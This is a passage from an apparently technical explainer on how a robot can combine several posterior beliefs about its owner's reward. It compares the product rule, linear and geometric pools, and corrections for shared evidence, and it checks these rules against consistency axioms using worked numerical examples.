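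The researchers tested the method in three grid worlds and three standard control tasks. In the results below, 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is the score of random actions. (A score can exceed 100 because training on the true reward does not always find the best policy.)

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
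| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The gains in the grid worlds are large, but the results in the last column also used the most feedback. When the researchers held the total number of samples fixed, combining all four kinds of feedback scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3 in the three grids. Comparisons alone did better in the second and third, with 70.0 and 74.5. The best result in each grid came from a pair, such as demonstrations with ratings, which scored 99.1 in the cliff world. So combining two complementary kinds of feedback can help a great deal, but dividing a small number of samples among more kinds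 can hurt.

Merging the evidence also worked better than merging the finished rewards. When the researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and averaged the results, the score was 54.9 in the cliff world, 47.3 in the trap world and 59.9 in Lunar Lander. Baur and colleagues attribute the weaker results to differences in scale and shaping between the models.

They also made one kind of feedback much less reliable than the model assumed. In the cliff and sparse-reward worlds, the combined method kept at least 90% of its score when the faulty feedback was comparisons, ratings or stops. With faulty demonstrations, it kept only 38% in the cliff world and 50% in the sparse-reward world. Using several sources therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a faulty one, and multiplying the evidence can go badly wrong when one source gives strong evidence that conflicts with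 the rest.

All the feedback in these experiments came from simulated people, whose errors in one kind of feedback were independent of their errors in another. A real person who misjudges a trajectory in a comparison is likely to misjudge it in a rating as well.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a software fault stores the kitchen posterior twice, and the robot mistakes the copy for evidence from another room. The product rule raises "speed" from 0.70 to 0.79, though the robot has learned nothing new. With ten copies, it reaches 0.98. The robot can't detect the error from the posteriors alone, because ten independent kitchens could have produced the same ten posteriors.

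Exact copies are easy to guard against, but it is harder to guard against errors that recur because one designer writes every proxy. Suppose the test-track designer, for whom β is 0.5, writes proxies for five such tracks. Each smooth proxy multiplies the odds that the passenger minds hard stops by 7.4, so five of them raise even odds to about 22,000 to 1. If the designer wrote the first proxy carefully and pasted it into the other four tracks, the odds should still be 7.4 to 1.

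A shared misunderstanding has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the designer has read the slider for hard stops backwards, and so writes the opposite of what they intend on every track. A robot that allows for this will be 80% confident after one smooth proxy and 90% confident after five. It will never go above 90%, however many tracks the designer works on, because more proxies cannot show whether the designer understood the slider. Booth and colleagues studied experts who mistakenly scored each situation by how good it looked, and this error would probably recur across environments.

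Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones. If n sources have normally distributed errors with equal variances, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If sources have a correlation of 0.5, five of them are worth 1.67 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. An independent second designer could therefore be more useful than any number of further proxies from the first designer.

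In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) worked out the equivalent for yes-or-no reports. In their simulated worlds, two sources each make three reports about a hidden fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. A source can have an error that affects all its reports, and each report can also have its own error. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from the same source are worth, and the average squared error of two simple policies relative to the correct posterior.

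| Correlation between a source's reports | Worth of three agreeing reports | Error from counting every report | Error from counting one report per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0 |

Counting each source once discards evidence whenever the reports are not exact copies. When their correlation is 0.3, this does more harm than treating them as independent.

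The researchers gave 2,976 of these problems to current language models and told them exactly how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. When the reports were independent, telling these models to count each source once made their answers worse. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies of a report almost as much weight as three independent reports, so the same instruction helped it when dependence was high. The best models can evidently do this arithmetic, but someone who merges reward posteriors will rarely know the correlation.

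### Allowing for shared evidence

If the robot knows which evidence two sources share, it can correct for the overlap exactly by multiplying the two posteriors and dividing by the belief that follows from the shared evidence alone, as Dietrich shows. In effect, the shared evidence becomes part of the common prior. Two copies of the kitchen posterior share all their evidence, so the robot divides by the kitchen posterior and "speed" stays at 0.70.

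The correction can change the conclusion. Suppose the robot had read a note from the owner before interpreting either proxy, and the note alone would have moved its belief from the original prior to (0.30, 0.30, 0.40). If the kitchen and workshop posteriors both include the note, the correct merged belief is about (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), not (0.18, 0.18, 0.64). The evidence specific to the two rooms cancels out almost exactly, and the extra confidence in "both" came from counting the note twice.

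With three or more sources, two may share evidence that a third lacks. Dietrich's method then requires a separate belief for each subgroup that shares evidence, and combines these beliefs step by step. In the worst case, n sources require 2ⁿ − 1 beliefs, or 1,023 for ten sources. If the sources can communicate the shared evidence, it is usually simpler to pass it to every source before merging.

When the overlap is unknown, a common remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power w below one before multiplying. In terms of the posteriors, this is

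p(θ) ∝ p₀(θ)^(1−nw) · p₁(θ)^w ⋯ pₙ(θ)^w.

With w = 1 this is the product rule, and with w = 1/n it is the geometric pool with equal weights, which leaves identical posteriors unchanged. For the normally distributed errors above, the correct power is 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). In the two-room example, "both" has probability 0.64 with w = 1, 0.52 with w = 3/4 and 0.40 with w = 1/2. It is the most likely in all three cases, but the robot becomes much less sure of it as w falls.

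Engineers use a version of this called covariance intersection to combine position estimates from several sensors. Koliander and colleagues explain that it is closely related to the geometric pool for normal distributions and is designed never to understate the uncertainty of the result. Suppose two estimates of a reward weight each have a variance of 4. Multiplying them, with a flat prior, gives a variance of 2, which is right only if their errors are independent. The average of the two estimates has a variance of 2(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The geometric pool gives 4, which is correct when the errors are identical and too high otherwise.

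A single power may also be unsuitable for partly shared evidence. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that each had one private observation and shared a third. The best power, 0.6, still performed measurably worse than the correct posterior because the right discount depended on what the sources had observed in each case.

Fractional powers are least suitable when environments contain different features, which is also when independent reward design is most useful. Suppose a robot starts at even odds that its passenger dreads skidding. A rainy track raises its confidence to 90%, and a dry track provides no evidence either way. The product rule keeps the robot's confidence at 90%. Fractional powers with w = 1/2 reduce the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75% confidence, because they discount the only evidence about skidding as though the dry track had repeated it.

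## Averaging the beliefs with linear and geometric pools

If the models behind a robot's posteriors may be wrong, or if it is unclear how much evidence the posteriors share, the robot can average them instead of multiplying them. The linear pool averages the probabilities, while the geometric pool averages their logarithms. The two pools differ most when one posterior gives a reward almost no probability and another gives it a high probability.

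### Two kinds of average

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the posteriors and w₁, …, wₙ non-negative weights that sum to one. The linear pool is

p(θ) = w₁p₁(θ) + … + wₙpₙ(θ),

and the geometric pool is

p(θ) ∝ p₁(θ)^w₁ ⋯ pₙ(θ)^wₙ.

With equal weights, the two-room example comes out as follows:

| | speed | care | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen posterior | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Workshop posterior | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
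| Linear pool | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Geometric pool | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Product rule | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The linear pool leaves "both" at 0.25 because each posterior has it at 0.25. The robot ends up with the beliefs it would have if a fair coin had decided which of the two posteriors was right. The geometric pool makes "both" the most likely reward because it averages odds. "Both" is 0.36 times as likely as "speed" in the kitchen posterior and 5 times as likely in the workshop posterior. The geometric mean of these ratios is 1.34, so the pool gives "both" about 0.40 and "speed" about 0.30.

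Averaging evidence is more cautious than adding it up. *Opinion Pooling*, a recent survey of the field by Elkin and Pettigrew, gives the example of two people who share a prior about a coin's bias and watch different tosses. One sees 20 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 80 in 200. The geometric pool of their posteriors is the belief that someone with the same prior would reach after seeing 50 heads in 150 tosses. Together they saw 100 heads in 300 tosses, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but only half the number of tosses.

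The geometric pool also depends on how finely the robot divides the possibilities. If the robot considers only whether the owner wants both things or just one, each posterior gives "both" 0.25, and so does their geometric pool. If it lists "speed" and "care" separately, the geometric pool gives "both" 0.40, because the two posteriors disagree about how to divide the remaining 0.75 between speed and care. The linear pool gives 0.25 either way. A robot that uses the geometric pool should therefore apply it to its most detailed list of rewards and add up the results afterwards.

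### Rewards that one source rules out

Under the linear pool, the merged probability of a reward is at least wᵢ times the probability that source i gives it. The geometric pool has no such lower bound. If one source gives a reward a probability of 0.1% and the other gives it 50%, then with equal weights the linear pool gives it about 25% and the geometric pool about 3%. If one source gives it zero, the geometric pool does too, which Koliander and colleagues call the "veto property".

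A veto is useful when the source has good grounds for it. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example with two sources and three outcomes, much like the two-room example. Each source assigns a probability of 0.04% to a different outcome and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A natural reading is that each has found strong evidence against one outcome. The geometric pool gives the third outcome 94.6%. The linear pool gives it only 50%, and gives 25% to each outcome that one source has nearly ruled out.

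The geometric pool can nearly rule out the true reward because of a mistake in one posterior. Suppose the owner wants only speed but slowed the robot down because its motor was loud, so the robot's workshop posterior is (0.0001, 0.75, 0.2499). When this is combined with the kitchen posterior, the geometric pool gives the true reward less than 2%, while the linear pool gives it 35%.

If every possible reward is given zero probability by at least one source, the geometric pool does not exist, because all the products are zero. Dietrich and List avoid this by requiring each source to give every possibility a positive probability. A robot that stores its posteriors as samples, as in independent reward design, has a similar problem in practice, because two sets of samples of continuous reward weights will almost never share a value. It can form the linear pool by mixing the samples in proportion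 to the sources' weights, but it needs densities to multiply the posteriors or powers of them. Koliander and colleagues describe work on large data sets that first fits a smooth density to each set of samples.

A family of compromises lies between the two pools:

p(θ) ∝ (w₁p₁(θ)^α + … + wₙpₙ(θ)^α)^(1/α).

Setting α = 1 gives the linear pool, and letting α shrink towards zero gives the geometric pool. With α = 1/2, the original two-room posteriors merge to about (0.35, 0.35, 0.31), and the true reward in the motor example gets 25%. As long as α is positive, no single source can veto a reward outright, and Koliander and colleagues suggest a larger α for risk-averse users. The main drawback is that the rescaling factor usually requires numerical integration, even for normal distributions, and this becomes hard when the reward has many features.

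### When the sources disagree about a number

The contrast is sharper for a continuous reward weight. Suppose two sources have normal posteriors for the same weight, one centred on 0 and the other on 4, each with a variance of 1. The prior is flat, and both pools count the two sources equally.

| | Mean | Variance | Peaks | Probability that the weight is between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source alone | 0 or 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
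| Linear pool | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Geometric pool | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Product rule | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.84 |

With m for the merged mean, and μᵢ and σᵢ² for each source's mean and variance, the variance of the linear pool is

Σ wᵢ(σᵢ² + (μᵢ − m)²).

Here the sources' own variances contribute 1 and the distance between their means contributes 4. The geometric pool is again a normal distribution, with variance 1 / Σ(wᵢ/σᵢ²), which does not depend on the means. Neither does the variance of the product rule, which is 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²) under a flat prior. If the second source were centred on 10 instead of 4, the linear pool's variance would rise to 26, while the geometric pool's would stay at 1 and the product rule's at 0.5.

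The geometric pool and the product rule both put most of their probability in a region where each source puts little. That is sensible if the sources' errors are ordinary, independent and as large as reported. But such errors would produce a gap of 4 or more only about once in 200 cases, so a gap this large is a reason to suspect one of the models. Only the linear pool becomes less certain when the gap is large.

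The geometric pool also favours confident sources. If the source centred on 4 had a variance of 9, the geometric pool would have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 1.8, even with equal weights. The linear pool would still have a mean of 2, with a variance of 9. This preference for confident sources improves the estimate when a narrow posterior reflects more evidence, but harms it when the posterior is narrow because the robot assumed too large a β.

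### Setting the weights

Equal weights are the usual default, but more competent sources can be given more weight. In the linear pool, if exactly one source's model is right, each source's weight should be the probability that its model is the right one. A robot that is 80% sure the kitchen model is right and 20% sure the workshop model is right should use weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which give (0.57, 0.18, 0.25). Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. In the geometric pool, a weight below 1 reduces how much a source's evidence counts, so a source with a weight of 0.2 is treated as if it had made a fifth of its observations.

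Some methods calculate the weights from the posteriors alone. One that Koliander and colleagues describe finds how far each source's posterior is from the one most distant from it, and gives the source less weight the larger that distance is. This favours moderate opinions, which could be a serious mistake for reward beliefs. A single rainy test track among a dozen dry ones would look like an outlier, though it is the only track with any evidence about skidding. Another method, from covariance intersection, chooses the weights that make the geometric pool as narrow as possible. When the reward has only one weight to learn, this method gives all the pooling weight to the most confident source.

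Coverage matters as well as competence. If the rainy track makes a robot 90% sure that its passenger dreads skidding and a dry track leaves it at 50%, a linear pool with equal weights gives 70%. The robot could keep the 90% by giving the rainy track all the weight, but it would then lose whatever it learned about hard stops on the dry track. It would do better to rely on the rainy track for skidding and the dry track for braking.

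A linear pool cannot do this in general. Suppose that in the two-room example the robot gives the kitchen a weight of 0.9 for "speed" and the workshop a weight of 0.9 for "care". Each reward then has a merged probability of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635, for a total of 1.27. But both posteriors give "speed or care" a probability of 0.75, so any weighted average of the two is also 0.75. Rescaling the three probabilities to sum to one would reduce "both" to 0.16, although the posteriors agree on 0.25. Dietrich and List explain that the weights must be the same for every proposition to guarantee that the result is a probability distribution. The robot could pool each feature's weight separately and then treat the features as independent, but that would discard what the sources had learned about trade-offs between them.

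A third way to set the weights is by past accuracy. Nobody observes the true reward directly, but the robot can check each source's predictions, such as which of two plans the owner will choose. For the linear pool, a natural method is to multiply each source's weight by the probability it gave to the new evidence, then rescale the weights so they sum to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew take this rule from a 1968 theorem by Howard Raiffa.

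Suppose the owner tells the robot to hurry up, and the robot gives this remark a probability of 0.8 under "speed", 0.2 under "care" and 0.5 under "both". The remark then has a probability of 0.695 under the kitchen posterior and 0.305 under the workshop posterior, so if the two posteriors had equal weights before, their weights become 0.695 and 0.305. Elkin and Pettigrew defend such shifts with the example of two equally expert racegoers, one of whom thought it very likely that a certain horse had won the day before. That person earns more weight when both read in the newspaper that the horse did win.

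### Scoring rules and learned weights

Another way to choose between the pools is to decide how to score predictions. A scoring rule scores a source on the probabilities it reported and what happened. The rule is proper if honest reporting maximises the source's expected score. Two common proper rules are the quadratic score, 2p(j) − Σp(k)², where j is the actual outcome and the sum runs over all outcomes k, and the logarithmic score, ln p(j). A forecaster who reports a 70% chance of rain gets a quadratic score of 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score distinguishes much more sharply than the quadratic score between probabilities of 1% and 0.1%.

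Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match each scoring rule to a pool. They imagine a forecaster who hires several experts, pays each one their score multiplied by their weight, and receives the score of a single merged forecast. The linear pool maximises the forecaster's worst-case profit under the quadratic score, and the geometric pool does so under the logarithmic score. In both cases, the profit is the same for every outcome. In the two-room example, it is 0.21 with the quadratic score and 0.47 with the logarithmic score, whichever reward is true.

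This profit is also the improvement over picking an expert at random according to the weights, and beating a random pick is a low standard. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a fairground contest in which three people guess that a 91 kg marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kg. The average guess has a squared error of 21.8, compared with an average of 31.3 for a random pick, but the best guess has an error of only 4. The gap between the pool and the best expert can be much wider with the logarithmic score. In the motor example, where the owner wants only speed, the geometric pool scores −4.0 and a random pick would average −4.8, but the kitchen posterior alone scores −0.4 and the linear pool scores −1.0.

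The match between scores and pools also lets the robot learn the weights. In each round, the robot chooses weights, the sources make predictions, and the robot sees the outcome. It then moves the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the merged score. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that after T rounds with n sources, the robot's total score is at most 3M√(nT) below that of the best fixed weights in hindsight, where M bounds how steeply the expected score can change with the forecast. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the predictions and outcomes.

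For two sources and the quadratic score, M can be 2, so the bound is about 8.5√T. After 100 rounds, the bound allows an average shortfall of 0.85 per round on a scale from −1 to 1, which is almost no guarantee. After 10,000 rounds, it allows 0.085. A robot that learned the owner's choice between two plans ten times a day would need almost three years to reach 10,000 rounds, though learning should usually be faster than the worst case.

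The proof requires a score with a lower limit, which the logarithmic score lacks. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) show that no method can give a similar guarantee for the geometric pool against an unrestricted adversary. Suppose the robot gives one of two sources at least half the weight. The adversary makes that source give the true outcome a probability of e^(−T), while the other gives it 50%. The robot loses at least about T/2 points in this one round. If the other source is perfect from then on, the robot can never make up the loss.

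If every source is calibrated, however, the expected shortfall of the paper's algorithm grows no faster than √T log T. The result still holds if no source understates the probability of an outcome by more than a constant factor. Reward posteriors can be wrong by large factors. For example, the robot that assumed β = 2 for a test-track designer whose real β was 0.5 understated the chance that the passenger did not mind hard stops by a factor of about 350. Such errors are less worrying with the linear pool because its floor limits the damage one source can do.

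### Which average suits reward beliefs

Elkin and Pettigrew report an accuracy argument for the linear pool. If a merged belief is not a weighted average of the sources' beliefs, some alternative has higher expected accuracy under every source's beliefs. In the two-room example, the linear pool has a higher expected quadratic score than the geometric pool under both the kitchen and the workshop posterior. But it also scores higher under both than the product rule, which is the correct answer if the evidence from the two rooms is independent and the models are right. Each posterior lacks the other room's evidence, so we can infer little from their agreement about what a robot with both sets of evidence should believe. Elkin and Pettigrew apply the argument mainly to groups whose members must be able to endorse the collective opinion, such as a board that may be liable for its decisions.

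They also report a result that counts against the linear pool. Suppose a robot would adopt either source's probability if it saw only that one, and a linear pool of the two, with some weight on each, if it saw both. No prior beliefs can justify this policy unless the robot is certain in advance that the sources will agree. Many other pools fail the same test, so the result does not favour the geometric pool in particular.

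Dietrich and List recommend the geometric pool when the sources have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, as two models of one designer do when applied to the same proxy. Suppose a robot that receives the smooth proxy considers β = 0.5 and β = 2 equally likely. It would be 88% confident that hard stops matter under β = 0.5 and 99.97% confident under β = 2. The geometric pool gives 99.3%, the same confidence the robot would have if it were certain that β was 1.25. The linear pool gives 94%, which is the correct Bayesian answer because the two models make the smooth proxy equally probable overall and so keep equal weights.

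Shared evidence therefore does not justify the geometric pool on its own. If the robot thinks one of its models is right but does not know which, it should use the linear pool, even if it used every model to interpret the same proxy.

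## Testing a merging rule for consistency

While merging beliefs, a robot makes several choices that have nothing to do with what its owner wants. It can merge the kitchen and workshop posteriors before or after updating on a new remark from the owner, describe the possible rewards in more or less detail, and take the rooms in any order. Ideally, none of these choices would affect the result. Statisticians and philosophers have turned this demand and a few similar ones into axioms and worked out which rules satisfy them, but no useful rule satisfies them all.

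### Six axioms

In the table below, Pool(p₁, …, pₙ) is the merged distribution. An event A is any set of rewards, such as "speed or both". L is the likelihood of a piece of evidence, and p^L is the distribution p after updating on that evidence, so p^L(θ) ∝ p(θ)L(θ).

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | If all sources have the same distribution, merging returns it | Pool(p, …, p) = p |
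| Eventwise independence | The merged probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the sources give that event | Pool(p₁, …, pₙ)(A) = D(p₁(A), …, pₙ(A)), where D may differ between events |
| Marginalisation | Grouping rewards into broader categories before or after merging gives the same result | g(Pool(p₁, …, pₙ)) = Pool(g(p₁), …, g(pₙ)), where g adds up the probabilities in each category |
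| External Bayesianity | Updating every source on the same evidence and then merging gives the same result as merging and then updating | Pool(p₁^L, …, pₙ^L) = Pool(p₁, …, pₙ)^L |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | It makes no difference whether one source learns something before merging or the group learns it afterwards | Pool(p₁, …, pᵢ^L, …, pₙ) = Pool(p₁, …, pₙ)^L |
| Independence preservation | Events that every source treats as independent remain independent | If pᵢ(A and B) = pᵢ(A)pᵢ(B) for every i, the same holds for the merged distribution |

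In 1964, Albert Madansky proposed external Bayesianity, which concerns evidence that reaches every source. Fifty years later, Dietrich and List added individualwise Bayesianity, which concerns evidence that reaches only one source.

The three main rules do as follows:

| Axiom | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eventwise independence | Yes | No | No |
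| Marginalisation | Yes | No | No |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | No | No | Yes |
| Independence preservation | No | No | No |

This assumes that the linear and geometric pools give positive weight to at least two sources. A rule that copies one source passes every test except individualwise Bayesianity, but it ignores the other sources.

### A remark from the owner

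Suppose the owner makes a remark that is three times as likely under "speed" as under "care" or "both". The final probability of "speed" in the two-room example depends on who takes account of the remark, and when:

| Who updates on the remark | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot, after merging | 0.643 | 0.562 | 0.396 |
| Both sources, before merging | 0.506 | 0.562 | 0.663 |
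| Only the kitchen source, before merging | 0.463 | 0.426 | 0.396 |

External Bayesianity requires the first two rows to match, and individualwise Bayesianity requires the first and last to match. The geometric pool raises each posterior to the power of its weight. If every source has updated on a remark, the remark's likelihood ends up with the power w₁ + … + wₙ, which is 1. If only the kitchen source has updated on it, the power is 1/2, and a likelihood ratio of 3 shrinks to 1.7. The product rule gives each posterior a power of 1, so it handles the remark correctly when one source has updated on it, but when both have, the ratio of 3 becomes 9.

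If the robot knows about the overlap, it can easily fix the product rule's failure by treating the remark as part of the common prior, which brings "speed" back to 0.396.

The linear pool fails for a different reason. Updating a weighted average shifts weight towards the sources under which the evidence was more probable. With likelihoods of 3, 1 and 1, the remark's average likelihood is 2.4 under the kitchen posterior and 1.1 under the workshop posterior. Updating the merged belief therefore averages the two updated posteriors with weights of 0.69 and 0.31, which gives 0.643. Updating each posterior first and then averaging with the original equal weights gives 0.506.

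Dietrich (2016), in *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups*, calls this failure "a death penalty for the averaging rule" and adds that a group that breaks Bayes' rule can be led into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This is too harsh for a robot that keeps track of its weights. If the robot multiplies each source's weight by the probability that the source gave to the remark, as in the theorem credited to Raiffa, it gets 0.643 both ways. The axiom rules out this solution because it treats a merging rule as a fixed function of the current posteriors, which leaves out how well each source predicted earlier evidence.

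*Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the linear pool also passes the test with fixed weights when all the sources already agreed on the probability of what they learn. In the paper's example, three people are all 70% sure that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions, but disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. When they learn that the strain is real, the group's probability that the country needs the policies becomes 66.7% whether they pool or update first. They still agree with each other on the other propositions they agreed on before, so they can repeat the process with those.

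The posteriors from the two rooms both give "speed or care" a probability of 0.75. If the robot learns that the owner does not want both, "speed" ends up at 0.50 whether the robot pools the posteriors before or after updating. Suppose it learns instead that the owner does not want care alone. The two posteriors gave this evidence probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30, and "speed" ends up at 0.60 if the robot pools first and 0.45 if it updates first. The posteriors agree about the probability of a piece of evidence only if it is equally likely under "speed" and "care". The condition of Gordienko and colleagues therefore excludes exactly the evidence that could settle the disagreement between the rooms.

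### Describing the rewards in more or less detail

The robot may only need to know whether the owner wants speed, either alone or together with care. The probability of "speed or both" is 0.95 under the kitchen posterior and 0.30 under the workshop posterior.

| | Merge the three rewards, then add up | Add up, then merge |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Geometric pool | 0.700 | 0.741 |
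| Product rule | 0.821 | 0.844 |

The geometric pool gives two different answers because the sources disagree about how to divide the probability of "speed or both" between its two rewards. Adding the two rewards' probabilities before pooling hides this disagreement. In a discussion of *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a blog post on the problem, Alex Mennen similarly attributed the inconsistency in a three-expert example entirely to the experts' different beliefs about what would happen if the event in question did not occur.

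The post explains the product rule's result. The likelihood of evidence under a group of rewards is the average of its likelihoods under each reward, weighted by how probable each reward is, so it changes as the robot learns. The workshop evidence has a relative likelihood of 1 under "speed" and 10 under "both". The common prior makes "speed" twice as probable as "both", so the average is 4. After the kitchen evidence, "speed" is 2.8 times as probable, so the average is 3.4. A robot that adds up first uses 4 when it should use 3.4, which makes it too confident. The post describes a program for interpreting networks of probabilities that made the same mistake and worked better once it combined all the updates before grouping the outcomes.

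Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980, and McConway in 1981, that when there are at least three possibilities, only linear pools satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. The reason is that probabilities must add up. Let x be the list of probabilities that the sources give "speed", one number per source, and let y be the list for "care". If D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the functions that merge the probabilities of "speed", "care" and "speed or care", then

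D₁(x) + D₂(y) = D₃(x + y).

Suppose every source gives "care" a probability of zero. By eventwise independence, its merged probability is the same as it would be if the sources also agreed about everything else, in which case unanimity preservation makes it zero. So D₂(0) = 0, and setting y = 0 shows that D₁ and D₃ are the same function. The same argument shows that D₂ and D₃ are the same, so we can write all three as D, with D(x) + D(y) = D(x + y). The only such functions that never go negative are weighted sums, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ with non-negative weights, and unanimity preservation makes the weights sum to one. With only two possible rewards, the argument fails because there is no third reward to take up the remaining probability, and many other rules pass.

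McConway also proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to marginalisation. Dietrich and List say eventwise independence is practical because it lets a committee pool its opinions one question at a time and stops anyone from changing the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. But they see no reason why the group's probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the probability each person gives that combination, and not also on the probabilities that person gives snow and wind separately.

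A stronger objection to eventwise independence applies to reward beliefs. Each room's posterior gives "both" a probability of 0.25. An eventwise independent rule can use only these two numbers, so it would return the same probability for "both" even if neither room had provided evidence against anything in particular. The product rule can raise "both" to 0.64 only because it also uses each room's probabilities for "speed" and "care".

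### Evidence that everyone has and evidence that one source has

No merging rule that uses more than one source can satisfy marginalisation, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity together. Only linear pools satisfy the first two axioms, and a linear pool fails the third unless it copies a single source. Christian Genest proved this in 1984, as Pennock and Wellman (1999) recount in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*.

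If we give up marginalisation, we can use the geometric pool. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* showed that it is the only externally Bayesian rule under certain regularity conditions. Without these conditions, other rules also qualify. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) described all the externally Bayesian rules, which include geometric pools whose weights depend on the posteriors. The weights need only stay the same when all the sources update on the same evidence. For example, the odds of "speed" against "care" are 14 to 1 in the kitchen and 1 to 14 in the workshop, so they differ by a factor of 196. Shared evidence multiplies both odds by the same number, which leaves the factor unchanged, so a rule could use this factor to set the weights.

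*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) derives the geometric pools with fixed weights from external Bayesianity and unanimity, together with symmetry, continuity and a condition against degenerate rules. Dietrich and List find the extra axioms that others have used for this purpose technical and not compelling in themselves. *LLM-Prior* (2025), which uses the geometric pool to combine prior distributions, therefore overstates the case by calling it the only externally Bayesian rule. It also argues that the geometric pool always preserves log-concavity, a property of many single-peaked distributions such as the normal. The linear pool does not always preserve it, so it can have two peaks when two normal posteriors are far apart.

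Individualwise Bayesianity leads to multiplication, and the proof by Dietrich and List needs no regularity conditions. Start with n sources that all have the uniform distribution, and call their merged distribution P₀. Now replace the uniform distribution of the first source with its actual posterior p₁. This is the same as updating the uniform distribution on evidence whose likelihood is p₁, so by the axiom the merged distribution becomes proportional to P₀p₁. Replacing the next source's distribution gives P₀p₁p₂, and after n steps the result is

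Pool(p₁, …, pₙ) ∝ P₀ · p₁ ⋯ pₙ.

This holds for any set of posteriors that give every hypothesis nonzero probability, so every rule that satisfies the axiom multiplies the posteriors together. To find P₀, Dietrich and List consider sources that share a prior p and have learned nothing. The merged belief should then also be p, which requires P₀ ∝ 1/pⁿ⁻¹, and the formula becomes the product rule. If the sources have different priors but the same background information, they suggest using the geometric pool of the priors as the group's prior.

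The product rule therefore does not always leave uniform beliefs uniform. If the kitchen and workshop posteriors each gave every reward a probability of one third, the product rule would give "both" a probability of 0.50. This is reasonable, because "both" started at 0.20 and each room's evidence raised it.

No merging rule can satisfy both external and individualwise Bayesianity. Suppose two sources update on the same evidence, with likelihood L. External Bayesianity requires multiplying the merged belief by L, whereas applying individualwise Bayesianity to each source in turn requires multiplying it by L². After rescaling, the results agree only if L has the same value for every reward it does not rule out.

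Dietrich studied this conflict for six kinds of evidence. The table shows which powers a rule may raise the posteriors to, assuming that the rule leaves uniform beliefs uniform and that small changes in the posteriors never cause jumps in the result.

| Who may learn the evidence | Evidence that only rules rewards out | Evidence that can also shift the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Always every source | No negative powers, and at least one positive | Powers that sum to one |
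| Always exactly one source | All powers positive | All powers equal to one |
| Any group of sources | All powers positive | No rule works |

The middle column is so permissive because when evidence only rules rewards out, every likelihood is 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. Dietrich also proved that none of these solutions works if the sources are allowed to contradict each other so completely that every reward has zero probability under at least one of them. In that case, only rules that follow a single source can work, and even those fail for four of the six kinds of evidence.

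Written rewards belong in the right-hand column, because a proxy makes some rewards more probable than others without ruling any out. But the robot could move them to the middle column by expanding its list of possibilities from the three rewards to every combination of a reward, a kitchen proxy and a workshop proxy. Reading the kitchen proxy would then rule out every combination with a different kitchen proxy.

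Baccelli and Stewart (2020) show in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that the geometric pool works perfectly in such cases. They assume that the sources share a prior, that each learns for certain that the truth lies in some set, and that each reports its whole posterior. Suppose four rewards are equally likely, and one source rules out the fourth while another rules out the second and third. The geometric pool correctly gives the first reward a probability of 1, while the linear pool with equal weights gives it only 0.42. In general, every posterior is proportional to the prior on the possibilities that no source has ruled out, so their geometric pool is too. This holds for any positive weights that sum to one.

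In the two-room example, pooling geometrically over the extended list and then adding up the combinations gives "both" a probability of 0.64, the same as the product rule. Pooling over the three rewards gives 0.40. The geometric pool doesn't satisfy marginalisation, and the most serious consequence is that it can lose half the evidence when the robot sums over the proxies before pooling.

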